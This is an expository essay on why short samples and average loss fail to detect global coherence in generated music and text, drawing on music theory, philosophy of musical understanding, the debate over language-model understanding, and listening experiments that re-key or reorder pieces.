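# Local Fluency and Global Coherence in Generative Models: What Music Research Shows about Measuring Understanding

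## Why short samples cannot separate local fluency from global coherence

A generative model is a program that produces new text, music or images after training on existing examples. Many generative models build their output in sequence, choosing each word or note based on the ones before it. The output has local fluency if each short stretch is plausible given what came just before, and global coherence if its parts fit together across its whole length. Music or writing can be locally fluent without being globally coherent, and someone who examines only short excerpts may be unable to tell.

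A three-minute piano piece could open in C major, move naturally from each bar to the next, and close with a firm, conventional ending in F sharp major, a key that shares only two of its seven notes with C major. No ten-second excerpt would contain a mistake, because the fault lies in how the ending relates to the opening.

The script of *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film from 2016, was written by a neural network and has a similar fault. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) observes that the individual lines mostly make sense but no plot connects them. Language models have improved a lot since then, but the measurement problem is still open, at least for music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) states that "no accepted measure distinguishes a coherent three-minute form from locally plausible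 drift".

### Musical terms and distant relations

Western tonal music uses twelve tones, the piano notes from one C up to the B above it. A chord is a group of tones, usually three, that sound together. A key is a family of tones and chords that regularly occur together, and its tonic is the tone or chord on which the music comes to rest. A chord's role depends on the key it appears in. *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception* (Tillmann and Bigand, 2004) points out that a C major chord is the stable tonic in the key of C major but a less stable chord in the key of G major.

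A cadence is a short chord formula that marks a temporary or final ending. A phrase is a stretch of music roughly comparable to a sentence, and it normally ends with a cadence. Several phrases make up a section, such as a verse or a chorus. Pieces often change key, and a piece that ends in the key in which it began has tonal closure. The piano piece above lacks tonal closure.

Cheung, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *The right inferior frontal gyrus processes nested non-local dependencies in music*, define a dependency as a rule that binds two elements of a sequence. The dependency is local if one element directly follows the other and nonlocal if other elements come between them. In music, the last two chords of a cadence depend on each other locally, while the opening and closing keys form a nonlocal dependency that spans the whole piece. Nonlocal dependencies are common in language. In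 "Mary, who went to my university, often said that she", an example from *Parallels in the sequential organization of birdsong and human speech*, "she" refers to "Mary", nine words earlier.

Dependencies can also nest inside one another, like brackets. In the sentence "The song the bird sang was beautiful", the link between "the bird" and "sang" sits inside the link between "the song" and "was beautiful". Theorists draw sentences, and sometimes pieces of music, as trees because of this nesting.

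### Predicting the next event

In next-event prediction, a model receives a sequence up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Claude Shannon proposed a simple version for language in 1948, the n-gram model, which bases each prediction only on the previous n − 1 events. It is also called a Markov model of order n − 1. For chord sequences, a model with n = 2 is a table of how often each chord follows each other chord. *Formal models of Structure Building in Music, Language and Animal Song* (Zuidema, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) reviews the uses of n-gram models in language, music and birdsong.

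Predicting music from recent context works fairly well. Several studies in the review found that n = 3 worked best for melody or harmony, though their datasets were too small to be conclusive. *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition* reports that IDyOM, a statistical model that learns from a corpus of Western tonal music, accounts for up to 83% of the variance in listeners' pitch expectations. Such models capture at least part of how people listen.

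The usual score for a predictor is its average loss. The loss on an event is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that event, so it is one bit for a fair coin flip and about 3.6 bits for a choice among twelve equally likely possibilities. Perplexity, a standard score for language models, is two raised to the average loss in bits.

The sentence about Mary shows the weakness of n-grams. With n = 5, the model predicts the pronoun from only the words "university, often said that", which do not favour "she" over "he". Raising n greatly increases the amount of data needed. With twelve tones, there are about 62 billion possible ten-note contexts, far more than any collection of melodies could cover. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that n-grams of any size fail to capture syntax. Clauses can nest inside clauses, so for any n, some sentence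 will separate a subject from its verb by a longer stretch of words.

Today's neural models use far longer contexts and have no such table to fill, but the person or metric evaluating their output also has a limited context.

### The window argument

A window is the length of output that a listener, metric or judge considers at once. In a listening test, the window cannot be longer than the clip. Tillmann and Bigand describe people as hearing even a whole piece through a short sliding window, the "perceptual present", which researchers estimate at five to ten seconds.

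Suppose two sources of music produce the same distribution over windows of k events, so that any given window is equally probable under both. An evaluator trying to identify the source of a window must rely on the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources, which is 1 whatever the window contains. Windows from more pieces only multiply this ratio by 1 again, so an evaluator who began at even odds is still at even odds after a million pieces. A better-trained ear or a better metric makes no difference, because any quantity computed from these windows has the same distribution under both sources. The evaluator needs either a longer window or some way to connect windows from the same piece.

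Suppose two sources generate pieces that open in one of twelve keys, all equally likely. The next 400 events contain no information about the opening key, and then the piece closes. Source A always closes in the opening key, while Source B picks the closing key at random.

A window too short to include both the opening and the close cannot separate these sources. Both generate the opening key and the 400 middle events in the same way. Their closing passages also match statistically. Source A copies its closing key from a random opening key, so across many pieces each of the twelve keys appears equally often at the end, as it does under source B.

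The evaluator can now compare the opening of each piece with its close. Source A produces a match every time and source B one time in twelve. A match is therefore 12 times as likely under A as under B, and two matches in a row are 144 times as likely. A single mismatch rules A out, and if B is the true source, this happens on the first piece eleven times in twelve.

This comparison needs only two short windows, if the evaluator knows they come from the same piece. In *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy*, Rogers and Pullum (2011) work out what can be achieved for strings of symbols by recording which blocks occur in the same string. A checker that passes or fails each k-symbol block separately will accept everything from source B, since every block in a B piece also occurs in some piece with proper closure. If it instead lists the blocks in each piece, it can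 reject a piece that opens in C and closes in F sharp.

Even a full count of blocks misses some relations. The strings AAABAAACAAA and AAACAAABAAA contain the same three-letter blocks in the same numbers, but B comes before C only in the first. If B and C stand for two themes surrounded by long stretches of accompaniment, a complete count of short excerpts does not determine which theme comes first.

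### Why average loss hardly registers the difference

Scoring whole pieces with a predictor that has access to all earlier events reveals only a small difference between A and B. Given the opening key, A's closing key adds no bits to the total, while B's adds log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits, once per piece. If the 400 events in between take 2 bits each, they total 800 bits, and B's lack of tonal closure raises the average from 2.000 to 2.009 bits per event, an increase of less than half a percent.

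The 2 bits are an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. *What is missing in deep music generation?* (2022) applied a Markov model to the melodies of a pop-song collection and found an average above one bit per note for nearly the whole length of a song. Even at one bit per event, the missing closure would add only 0.9%.

The difference of about 3.6 bits would show up with enough pieces, but ordinary variation between pieces is much larger. Suppose the loss on each event varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. The total over 400 events then has a standard deviation of 30 bits, about eight times the difference. An evaluator would have to average about 70 pieces just to reduce the random error to 3.6 bits, whereas comparing the two keys usually settles the matter in one or two pieces.

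Sharan and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. Let I be the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence, which is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. The best Markov model that uses only the last ℓ events has an average error of at most I/ℓ relative to an ideal predictor that knows the entire past.

Intuitively, a badly predicted event must carry information about the earlier past. Once the event has occurred, that information is inside the window and can improve later predictions. Only I bits of such information exist, so the bad predictions cannot go on for long. If the key were the only link between past and future in source A's pieces, I would be 3.6 bits, and a model with a window of 100 events could fall short by at most 0.036 bits per event, compared with the actual shortfall of 0.009 bits.

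That bound does not depend on the distance between the related events. Sharan and colleagues therefore read their theorem partly as a negative result about average error, which they consider a poor way to train or evaluate a model when long-range structure matters. One alternative they suggest is to score predictions only at selected points. In the twelve-key pieces, that point would be the closing key, where the ideal loss is zero for A and 3.6 bits for B.

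*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that the dilution can be extreme. It considers a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, whose task is to copy strings of zeros and ones. For a broad class of transformers, if the model copies ever longer stretches of some endless string correctly and with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer.

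Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the probability that the model would reproduce the final 1 collapsed, while the average losses on the two strings converged. Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, showed the same trend with more noise. The mistake affects one symbol in a long sequence, much as tonal closure depends on one key. They also prove that the training signal from such mistakes approaches zero as the sequence grows, so training on average loss does little to correct them.

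*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reported that LLaMA2, a model limited to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), had perplexity comparable to that of models with long context windows, although it could not handle long texts. LLaMA2 is now outdated, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) covers several other studies that also found a weak link between perplexity and long-text ability. The survey describes LongPPL, which computes perplexity only over tokens whose prediction depends on the wider context. LongPPL scores track performance on long texts. The remedy is the same as scoring the closing key alone, but it requires some way to find the tokens that matter.

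### When the short stretches do not match

The window argument assumes that the sources match exactly at short range, but real sources seldom do. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that human text stays about equally unpredictable from beginning to end, while text from language models becomes less predictable as it goes on. Music Transformer, a neural music generator from the late 2010s, drifted the other way. *What is missing in deep music generation?* reports that the last 30% of the model's pieces averaged less than one bit per note, which suggests overly predictable melodies. Newer music generators may drift differently or not at all.

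An evaluator who has only short windows could use either kind of drift to tell machine work from human work. This would not show that the evaluator can judge coherence, because they would have detected a difference in texture and learned nothing about plots or closing keys. Experiments on listeners can have the same problem. Cheung and colleagues note that earlier studies of musical hierarchy disrupted transitions between neighbouring chords along with the distant relations, so listeners could have been reacting to either.

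A locally matched comparison avoids this problem. Its two versions agree in the stretch being judged and differ only in a distant relation, as in one well-known experiment with Bach chorales. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) defines the relevant quantity as the information that the distant past provides about the next word once the recent words are known. When the opening is outside the window, this quantity at the closing key is 3.6 bits for source A and zero for source B. It is hard to estimate in natural text because that requires many passages with the same recent words and different earlier ones, but an experimenter who writes both versions can build in that match.

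### Output, producer and audience

Tests of coherence can address three separate questions: whether the output has global organization, whether the person or program that produced it represented that organization (held and used some internal record of it), and whether the audience notices it. People often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Tonal closure in a piece does not show how its producer achieved it. Source A might be a composer who remembers the home key, a program that stores it as one number, or a machine that replays other people's finished pieces. If every bar kept a faint trace of the opening key, a producer with a memory of only a few bars could return to that key each time by following the trace. Sharan and colleagues give a purer case, a process that repeats one binary sequence of length n forever. The output has structure at distance n, yet a predictor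 can continue it accurately from a number of recent symbols on the order of log n. Closure can also happen by luck, as it does in one of every twelve pieces from source B. And a failure to return home does not prove that the producer had no home key in mind, since an improviser can intend to end in C major and lose the way.

Tillmann and Bigand concluded from the listening experiments of their time that people with and without musical training depend mainly on local structure, at least in pieces between twenty seconds and three minutes long. If they are right, a panel of listeners' approval is weak evidence of global coherence, even when the panel hears the whole piece. They compare this to a brilliant speaker whose moment-to-moment eloquence leads an audience to forgive or miss the lack of overall structure, though they admit that they had no data on speech. Anyone with a transcript could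 still check the talk's structure, regardless of how the audience responded.

A panel that hears only short clips cannot judge whether the whole piece is coherent. If the panel gives high ratings to ten-second clips of a three-minute song, either source in the twelve-key example could have produced the song. Modrzejewski and colleagues ask researchers who run listening tests to state how long the excerpts were and whether they came from longer outputs.

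## What theories of music and language say understanding requires

Music theorists disagree about how much it matters that the piano piece starts in C major and ends in F sharp major. Some think that a listener who understands a piece grasps it as a single nested structure with the opening and closing keys at the top, so the mismatch is serious. Others think that understanding mainly means following the music from moment to moment, so the mismatch hardly matters. Philosophers and linguists similarly disagree about whether language models understand the text they produce.

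### Music as a tree

The Austrian theorist Heinrich Schenker (1868–1935) saw every tonal piece as the elaboration of a very simple core, the *Ursatz*. The notes in the score are the foreground. An analyst removes the decorative notes to reach a sparser middle layer, then keeps removing notes until only the *Ursatz* is left. Tan (2010), in *Psychology of Music*, gives a C major example in which the melody falls E, D, C over a bass that moves C, G, C.

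The composer Fred Lerdahl and the linguist Ray Jackendoff turned a related idea into a theory of listening in *A Generative Theory of Tonal Music* (1983). They wanted to describe the structure that an experienced listener unconsciously assigns to a piece by the time it is over. Some of their rules define which structures are possible, and others, called preference rules, predict which of these a listener will tend to hear. The theory's four components are grouping, metre, time-span reduction and prolongational reduction. The first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" shows how they work.

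Grouping divides the line into units. The long note on "star" marks a boundary, so listeners hear two groups of seven notes inside a group of fourteen. A small group cannot cross the boundary of a larger one, and the whole piece counts as a group. Metre is a hierarchy of strong and weak beats, with a strong beat on the first syllable of each "twinkle".

Time-span reduction then picks the most important event in each unit, called its head, and passes only the heads up to the next level. With the usual accompaniment of C, F and G major chords, the tune reduces roughly like this:

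| Level | First half | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full melody | C C G G A A G | F F E E D D C |
| One note per pair | C G A G | F E D C |
| One head per four beats | C G | E (D) C |
| One head per half | C | (D) C |

In the first half, G ranks above A because G belongs to the tonic chord, C major, while A is over an F major chord. E ranks above F for the same reason. The D in brackets stays because Lerdahl and Jackendoff keep the two chords of a cadence together. The bass under the last row is C, G, C, as in Schenker's core.

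Prolongational reduction produces a second tree, which shows tension and relaxation. The opening C major chord stays in effect while the melody steps up to A and back, much as a sentence keeps its subject through an aside. Tension rises as the harmony leaves the tonic, and the final cadence releases it. Branches of this tree can cross the boundaries between groups.

Applying the same procedure to a whole piece leaves the opening tonic and the closing cadence at the top of the tree. In the piano piece, every lower branch could be correct while the top one joined two unrelated keys. Under Lerdahl and Jackendoff's theory, the wrong ending is therefore a large structural fault, even though it affects few notes.

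It is much less clear that listeners build the upper part of the tree. Tan counted well over 1,200 citations of the theory but relatively few rigorous tests, most of them on the preference rules. Listeners tend to hear group boundaries where the theory puts them, but this is evidence only about the lower branches. Tymoczko (2020), in *Review-Essay on Fred Lerdahl's Composition and Cognition*, knows of "no solid evidence" that listeners hear the recursive structures, or that composers of the period thought about them. He complains that Lerdahl's idealized listener retains every detail of the score, which leaves it unclear how closely real people resemble that listener. He does accept a shallower hierarchy, in which chords move within a scale and the scale itself sometimes changes.

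### Writing the tree as a grammar

Lerdahl and Jackendoff explain how to analyse an existing piece but give no rules for generating one, so Rohrmeier (2020), in *The Syntax of Jazz Harmony*, does not count their theory as a formal generative grammar. He proposes his own grammar for chords, based on two relations. In preparation, one chord leads to another, as G major leads to C major. In prolongation, a chord's influence extends over a longer stretch of music.

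A simplified version needs only three rules. C stands for any stretch of music controlled by a C major chord, and G and D are defined in the same way.

- C → G C (a G stretch prepares C)
- G → G G (prolongation)
- G → D G (a D stretch prepares G)

Starting from C, the rules can produce G C, then G G C, then G D G C. The first G belongs to a unit that prepares the final C, although two other chords come between them. Applying the rules repeatedly can make that gap as long as one likes. The rules are context-free, meaning that each replaces a symbol regardless of its neighbours. Such grammars can express both nesting and nonlocal dependencies.

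Rohrmeier extends his full grammar from single phrases to the main forms of jazz standards. His earlier paper, *A generative grammar approach to diatonic harmonic structure*, included a level for keys so that one grammar could cover changes of key and some aspects of large-scale form.

### Harmony as a chain

Music theorists have also long described harmony by listing which chords usually follow which. Walter Piston's 1948 textbook has a well-known table of this kind, which Rohrmeier describes as an intuitive Markov model.

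*Computational music analysis from first principles* (Tymoczko and Newman, 2024) shows how much harmonic structure a model can learn from local transitions. It uses hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes step by step and each state makes some observations more likely than others. One model inferred chords from the notes of 371 Bach chorales, and another inferred keys from those chords. Tymoczko and Newman specified that there were three types of chord and two types of key, but did not define them. Starting from random values, the models learned recognizable major and minor chords, as well as major and minor keys. The models' labels agreed with an expert's at least 85% of the time.

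This is good evidence that chords and keys are really there in the music and can be found without a tree, but it is not evidence that chorales lack large-scale organization. In the key model, the next key depends only on the present one. If someone used this model to compose, it would have no record of the opening key by the time it reached the close, so nothing would tie the two together. A model can therefore label every key correctly without representing tonal closure.

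However, a chain can produce tonal closure without a tree if its hidden state records both the home key and the current key. With twelve keys this takes 144 states, and if the chain may stop only when the two keys match, every piece will end in the key it began in. Remembering one more key would take 1,728 states. A grammar handles deeper nesting more compactly because it reuses the same rules at each level, and only a grammar can handle unlimited nesting. But real pieces are finite, so the argument for trees is mostly about compactness and whether listeners and composers actually use them.

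Prediction tests have not settled the matter. Tsushima, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) compared ordinary Markov models of chord sequences with hidden Markov models and context-free grammars, both of which learned categories of chords from data. The models with categories often predicted better, and the categories often matched the traditional functions of harmony. Because the hidden Markov models also predicted better, grouping chords into categories may explain much of the improvement. Average loss would also hardly reflect the relations between distant chords that a tree represents.

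### Concatenationism

The English writer Edmund Gurney rejected the architectural picture of music in *The Power of Sound* (1880). He thought that a listener's attention "is focussed on each part as it comes", and that pleasure in a whole piece is just the sum of the pleasures along the way. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson revived and refined this idea in *Music in the Moment* (1997), under the name concatenationism. London (1999), reviewing the book, sets out its four propositions:

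- **Understanding** centrally involves grasping individual bits of music and the immediate progressions between them. It does not centrally involve hearing a large span as a whole or grasping distant connections intellectually.
- **Enjoyment** comes only from the successive parts, and not from the whole as such or from relations between widely separated parts.
- **Form** is centrally a matter of how convincingly each moment and part follows the last.
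- **Value** rests wholly on how impressive the parts are and how convincingly they succeed one another.

Someone could agree that listeners can understand a symphony without grasping its overall plan and still think the plan makes the symphony better.

Levinson's main claim concerns "basic" understanding, by which he means the understanding essential to any worthwhile experience of music, not a beginner's understanding. He does not deny that large-scale form exists. Renero's *Experience and Consciousness* explains Levinson's notion of quasi-hearing, in which a person strictly hears one element of a melody but seems, without deliberate effort, to hear the surrounding span as well. A listener to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony can recognize the opening motif through its many transformations without knowing what sonata form is.

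According to London, Levinson has two main arguments. The first is that knowing a piece's large-scale form has little effect on what people hear as it plays. Learning that a piece is full of golden-section proportions, for example, will not make it sound any better. The second is that awareness of form is awareness of an arrangement, abstracted from the musical events themselves. Both arguments assume that a piece's value as music must lie in something a suitably prepared listener can hear.

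Levinson also concedes that awareness of form might make individual passages more impressive or transitions more convincing, and that it might help quasi-hearing. It might reveal aesthetic qualities that listeners would otherwise miss, or provide an intellectual pleasure of its own. But he concludes that its contribution is small in each case.

### The critics

London's main objection is that concatenationism hardly allows for listeners recognizing endings. He argues that anyone with a basic understanding of a piece would recognize whether the whole piece had ended or was about to. Levinson holds that a returning theme sounds familiar, and therefore fitting, without the listener having to think back to the beginning. London replies that to find a return fitting, a listener must already have some awareness of its role in closing the piece.

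I think the objection runs together two abilities.

A listener may need only local cues, such as a firm cadence and a slowing pulse, to recognize that a piece has stopped. The piano piece has a firm cadence in F sharp major, so a listener could correctly judge that it was over. London's objection is stronger when the listener has to recognize that a piece has returned to its opening key, because that requires some memory of the key.

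The philosopher Peter Kivy criticized Levinson in 2001 from the opposing position, architectonicism, which holds that conscious awareness of large-scale form is essential to appreciating many works. In a sonata movement, for example, the opening theme returns near the end in the home key. An architectonicist would say that a listener who finds the tune familiar but does not hear it as the return has missed part of the music.

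Levinson replies in *Musical Concerns* (2015). According to Theodore Gracyk's review of the book, Levinson appeals to psychology experiments, which he takes to favour concatenationism over other philosophers' claims about global listening. Levinson remarks that "the empirical has a way of trumping the logical". Gracyk finds him inconsistent, since elsewhere in the book he relies on untested generalizations, such as the claim that ethically superior songs improve the character of people who hear them repeatedly.

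The musicologist Erkki Huovinen argues that Levinson's concessions make him a qualified architectonicist. If awareness of form can improve how a listener hears a transition, the two camps differ about how much it helps. Huovinen also objects that Levinson ties both understanding and value to how convincing the music sounds, which makes it hard to explain how someone could understand a piece perfectly well and think it worthless.

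Renero would allow for degrees of understanding. She accepts that people must hear music bit by bit, but argues that knowing what one is listening to improves how one listens. If she is right, a listener who misses the return of a theme still understands the movement, but less well than one who notices it.

### What listeners need and what they happen to do

Much of this dispute mixes claims about what understanding requires with claims about what listeners usually do. Gurney's remark about attention describes what listeners do. Levinson and Kivy disagree about what understanding requires. Levinson claims that nobody needs explicit knowledge of form, while Kivy claims that many works demand it. Levinson also argues that such knowledge barely changes what people hear, which is a causal claim that experiments can test.

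An experiment in which listeners fail to notice a changed ending therefore supports Levinson only if ordinary, attentive listening sets the standard for understanding. On that premise, he can say that these listeners plainly understand the music, so noticing the ending cannot be necessary. Kivy can reject the premise, accept the same data, and say that the result shows how common it is to understand music incompletely.

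Lerdahl and Jackendoff can protect their tree from almost any result by saying that it describes an ideal listener, but then it no longer predicts anything about real listeners. Tymoczko points out that twelve-tone composers could also claim an ideal listener, one who hears all the structure in their music. His view of musical value is close to Levinson's, in that organization he cannot hear adds little to a piece for him.

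### The dispute about language models

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the classic argument that good behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. Its replies would be sensible, but Block thought the intelligence in them belonged to the programmers. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build the machine, but his argument requires only that it be logically possible.

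Block's machine also has perfect global coherence, since its programmers chose whole conversations that made sense. If Block is right, global coherence does not guarantee understanding. Levinson makes the complementary claim that grasping global form is not necessary for understanding.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as a speaker's intention, and argue that a system cannot learn this relation from form alone. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns the patterns in their messages. It then impersonates one of them and handles small talk well, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks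 are. The argument applies less directly to current models, many of which train on images as well as text and learn from feedback on their answers.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation. They base the distinction partly on evidence that the human brain handles language and reasoning in different networks. They judged the models of the time to be strong in formal competence and uneven in functional competence. Models have since improved greatly at reasoning, but the distinction is still useful.

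The distinction between formal and functional competence is not the same as the distinction between local and global. Formal competence includes matching a verb to a subject twenty words earlier, which is a nonlocal dependency, while functional competence includes knowing that a glass will break when it hits a stone floor, which may take only one sentence to express.

In their survey *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite a 2022 poll in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that tests designed for humans may not distinguish them.

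Researchers still disagreed widely in 2025 about whether language models understand. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced language models have understanding, beliefs and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, for example that a model answers questions. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing it involves believing it, so they accept that the model has these and related mental states unless someone gives a good reason not to. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, because a description of its low-level workings does not by itself rule out a mind.

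*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that correct exam answers show that a model understands a concept. An exam samples only a few questions, which works for people because their misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. A model could answer the same questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way no human would. In one example, a model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the rhymes are nonlocal dependencies, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

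### What would count as evidence

These positions ask for different evidence, so one result can satisfy some of them and leave others unmoved.

| Position | Evidence for understanding | Not enough alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lerdahl and Jackendoff | Judgements of grouping, tension and closure that fit a tree over the whole piece | Good guesses about the next chord |
| Levinson | Absorbed listening, with the ability to follow, reproduce and continue the music and grasp its expression | A correct diagram of the form |
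| Kivy | Awareness of large-scale form while listening, for works that call for it | Following each transition |
| Block | Sensible behaviour that comes from the right kind of internal processing | A transcript that a lookup table could have produced |
| Bender and Koller | A grasp of how words relate to things and intentions outside the text | Fluency learned from text alone |
| Mahowald and colleagues | Success on separate tests of reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and situation tracking | Good grammar |
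| Cappelen and Dever | Ordinary behaviour such as answering questions and making suggestions | Nothing further by default, though specific counterevidence could matter |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Correct explanations together with correct use of the same concept | A good exam score |

Block's standard requires evidence about a model's internal states, while Cappelen and Dever would start with its behaviour. Lerdahl and Jackendoff would treat a long, well-organized piece of music as stronger evidence of understanding than Levinson would.

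### If concatenationism is right

If Levinson is right about music, the absence of large-scale form does not by itself show a lack of understanding. A person could follow the piano piece with full attention, hum its themes, feel each change of mood and never notice that it ended in the wrong key. By his standard, that person has understood the essentials. To show otherwise, a critic would have to find a more local failure, such as an inability to tell a convincing continuation from an arbitrary one.

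Levinson's theory is about listeners, so it does not apply directly to generative models. One of his signs of understanding is the ability to continue a piece convincingly, which models do well. But he also looks for absorption in the music and a felt response to it, and continuing a piece well does not establish either. Concatenationism therefore removes one argument against a model's understanding, but does not by itself show that the model understands music.

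It is also a weaker defense of a model that writes prose. Tymoczko notes that listeners can enjoy the same music while following very different amounts of its structure, whereas language often has a definite meaning that people either understand or don't. If a witness statement puts the suspect in Paris on page 2 and in Rome at the same hour on page 40, each page may read well, but they cannot both be true.

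## Listening experiments that reorder or re-key whole pieces

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people hear large-scale organization in music. They change the key a piece ends in, or cut the piece into segments and rearrange them, and compare people's reactions to the altered version and the original. Most of the early experiments found little or no difference. Four experiments published in 2025 found clear effects of scrambling, even on people with no musical training. The experiments gave listeners different tasks and altered the music at different scales, which helps reconcile the results.

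### Changing the final key

The musicologist Nicholas Cook ran the first experiment on tonal closure in 1987. He took six excerpts of classical piano music, from 30 seconds to six minutes long, and made a second version of each by transposing its second half so that the excerpt ended in a different key from the one it began in. Transposition moves every note up or down by the same amount, so each half still made sense on its own. Apart from the join in the middle, the two versions differed only in how the end related to the beginning, which makes this close to a locally matched comparison.

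Beginning music students judged the versions for expressiveness, coherence, pleasure and completion. The final key affected their judgments only in the shortest excerpt, and only for coherence and completion. Farbood (2016), in *Memory of a Tonal Center After Modulation*, notes that this excerpt seemed to last about 30 seconds and changed key exactly halfway through. Listeners therefore had to remember the opening key for only about 15 seconds. The F sharp major ending of the imaginary three-minute piano piece would probably have bothered very few of these students.

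Marvin and Brinkman (1997), in *The perception of tonal closure by skilled musicians*, objected that Cook had mixed up whether listeners notice that a piece ends in a different key and whether they enjoy it less, since they might notice and enjoy it just as much. They therefore played 12 unaltered excerpts from recordings to 36 students at a professional music school and asked after each one whether it had ended in the key in which it began. Some excerpts stayed in one key, some moved to the dominant (a closely related key), and the rest moved to another key.

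The students were right 64% of the time. In their review of this research, Tillmann and Bigand report scores of 71% for theorists and musicologists, 61% for performers and 48% for composers. In their full paper, *The Effect of Modulation and Formal Manipulation on Perception of Tonic Closure* (1999), Marvin and Brinkman describe the overall result as above chance. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing how often "different" was the right answer. If the three kinds of excerpt were equally common, a student who said "different" every time would have scored 67%.

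In a second experiment, Marvin and Brinkman cut six keyboard pieces by Handel, each about a minute long, into quarters. They rearranged the quarters from ABCD into orders such as CDAB and DCBA, so that the pieces ended in a different key. Musicians who heard the originals and the rearrangements now answered the question about keys correctly 55% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Those with absolute pitch, who can name a note without hearing a reference note, did no better than the others.

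People may remember a key for longer than the second result suggests. Marvin and Brinkman suspected that some listeners had never worked out the opening key and so had nothing to compare the ending with. That seems plausible, since the rearranged pieces opened with music from the middle or end of the original. The rearrangements may also have lacked the usual signs of a key change.

### How long listeners remember a key

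Farbood measured memory of a key more directly. Fifty musically trained listeners moved a slider to show how much harmonic tension they felt as they heard sequences of piano chords. Each sequence established a key, moved to another for up to 21 seconds, and then returned. Listeners should feel some release at the return if they still remember the first key, and otherwise react as if the music were moving to another new key. The longer the music had stayed in the second key, the more their response to the return resembled their response to an ordinary key change.

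In a follow-up with 31 listeners, Farbood compared a return to the first key with a move to a third key, after 2 to 45 seconds away from the first. Reactions to the two differed reliably at 2, 10 and 30 seconds, but not at 20 or 45. She concluded that listeners retain a key for 15 to 20 seconds and that the evidence for anything longer was insufficient. The 30-second result may reflect a longer memory, but these sequences repeated one chord for most of their length, and many listeners said that any change was a relief.

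Real music gives listeners more cues for remembering the key than a series of plain chords does. Spyra (2022), in *Memory for temporally nonadjacent tonal centers mediated by musically salient features*, added melodic and rhythmic decoration and found that memory for the key lasted up to 33 seconds. Spyra and Farbood disagree about what makes people forget. Farbood found that memory for a key faded faster when the music had clear cadences in the new key, whereas Spyra found better memory when the chords in between followed ordinary harmonic patterns than when they were random or ambiguous.

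Even 33 seconds is only a small part of most pieces. A composer can refresh listeners' memory of the home key by returning to it, and a listener can recognize a returning theme without remembering its key. But if a piece leaves the home key for two minutes, these experiments give little reason to expect most listeners to notice whether it ends in that key.

### Reordering movements, sections and short chunks

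In 1984 Vladimir Konečni rearranged much larger units, the movements of Beethoven sonatas, and a year later Gotlieb and Konečni reordered Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. Neither change had a clear effect on how interesting, pleasing or expressive listeners found the music. In one comparison of two random orders of the variations, ratings differed on whether the music was warm or cold, but not on whether it was orderly, beautiful or worth owning.

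The musicologist Batt objected that Konečni should have tested musicians, and that whole movements and variations were too large to use as the units for reordering. Each is complete in itself, so reordering several leaves most of the musical structure intact. Batt proposed rearranging the sections within a movement instead, and used Mozart's Symphony in G minor, K. 550, as an example.

Karno and Konečni did this in 1992 with the symphony's first movement. Some of their versions no longer began and ended in the same key. Nonmusicians and music students rated the versions for interest, pleasingness, overall structure and how much they would like to own a recording. The average ratings were consistently higher for the original, but the differences were not statistically significant. Listeners may have had a small preference for the original that the experiment could not confirm. The consistency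 is weak evidence of one because the ratings are not independent. Someone who finds a recording pleasing will probably also want to own it.

Tillmann and Bigand (1996), in *Does formal musical structure affect perception of musical expressiveness*, tested reordering at a much shorter timescale. They cut three pieces, by Bach, Mozart and Schoenberg, into chunks of about six seconds and played the chunks in reverse order, with the notes within each chunk still running forwards. Twenty nonmusicians heard the originals and another 20 heard the reordered versions, and both groups rated the music on 29 scales.

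The ratings differed strongly between the three pieces, so listeners were responding to differences in the music. Reversing the order of the chunks had a small effect on ratings of the Schoenberg and did not change how expressive or coherent listeners found the Bach and Mozart. Tillmann and Bigand concluded that a short chunk contains enough information to determine how expressive the music sounds to nonmusicians.

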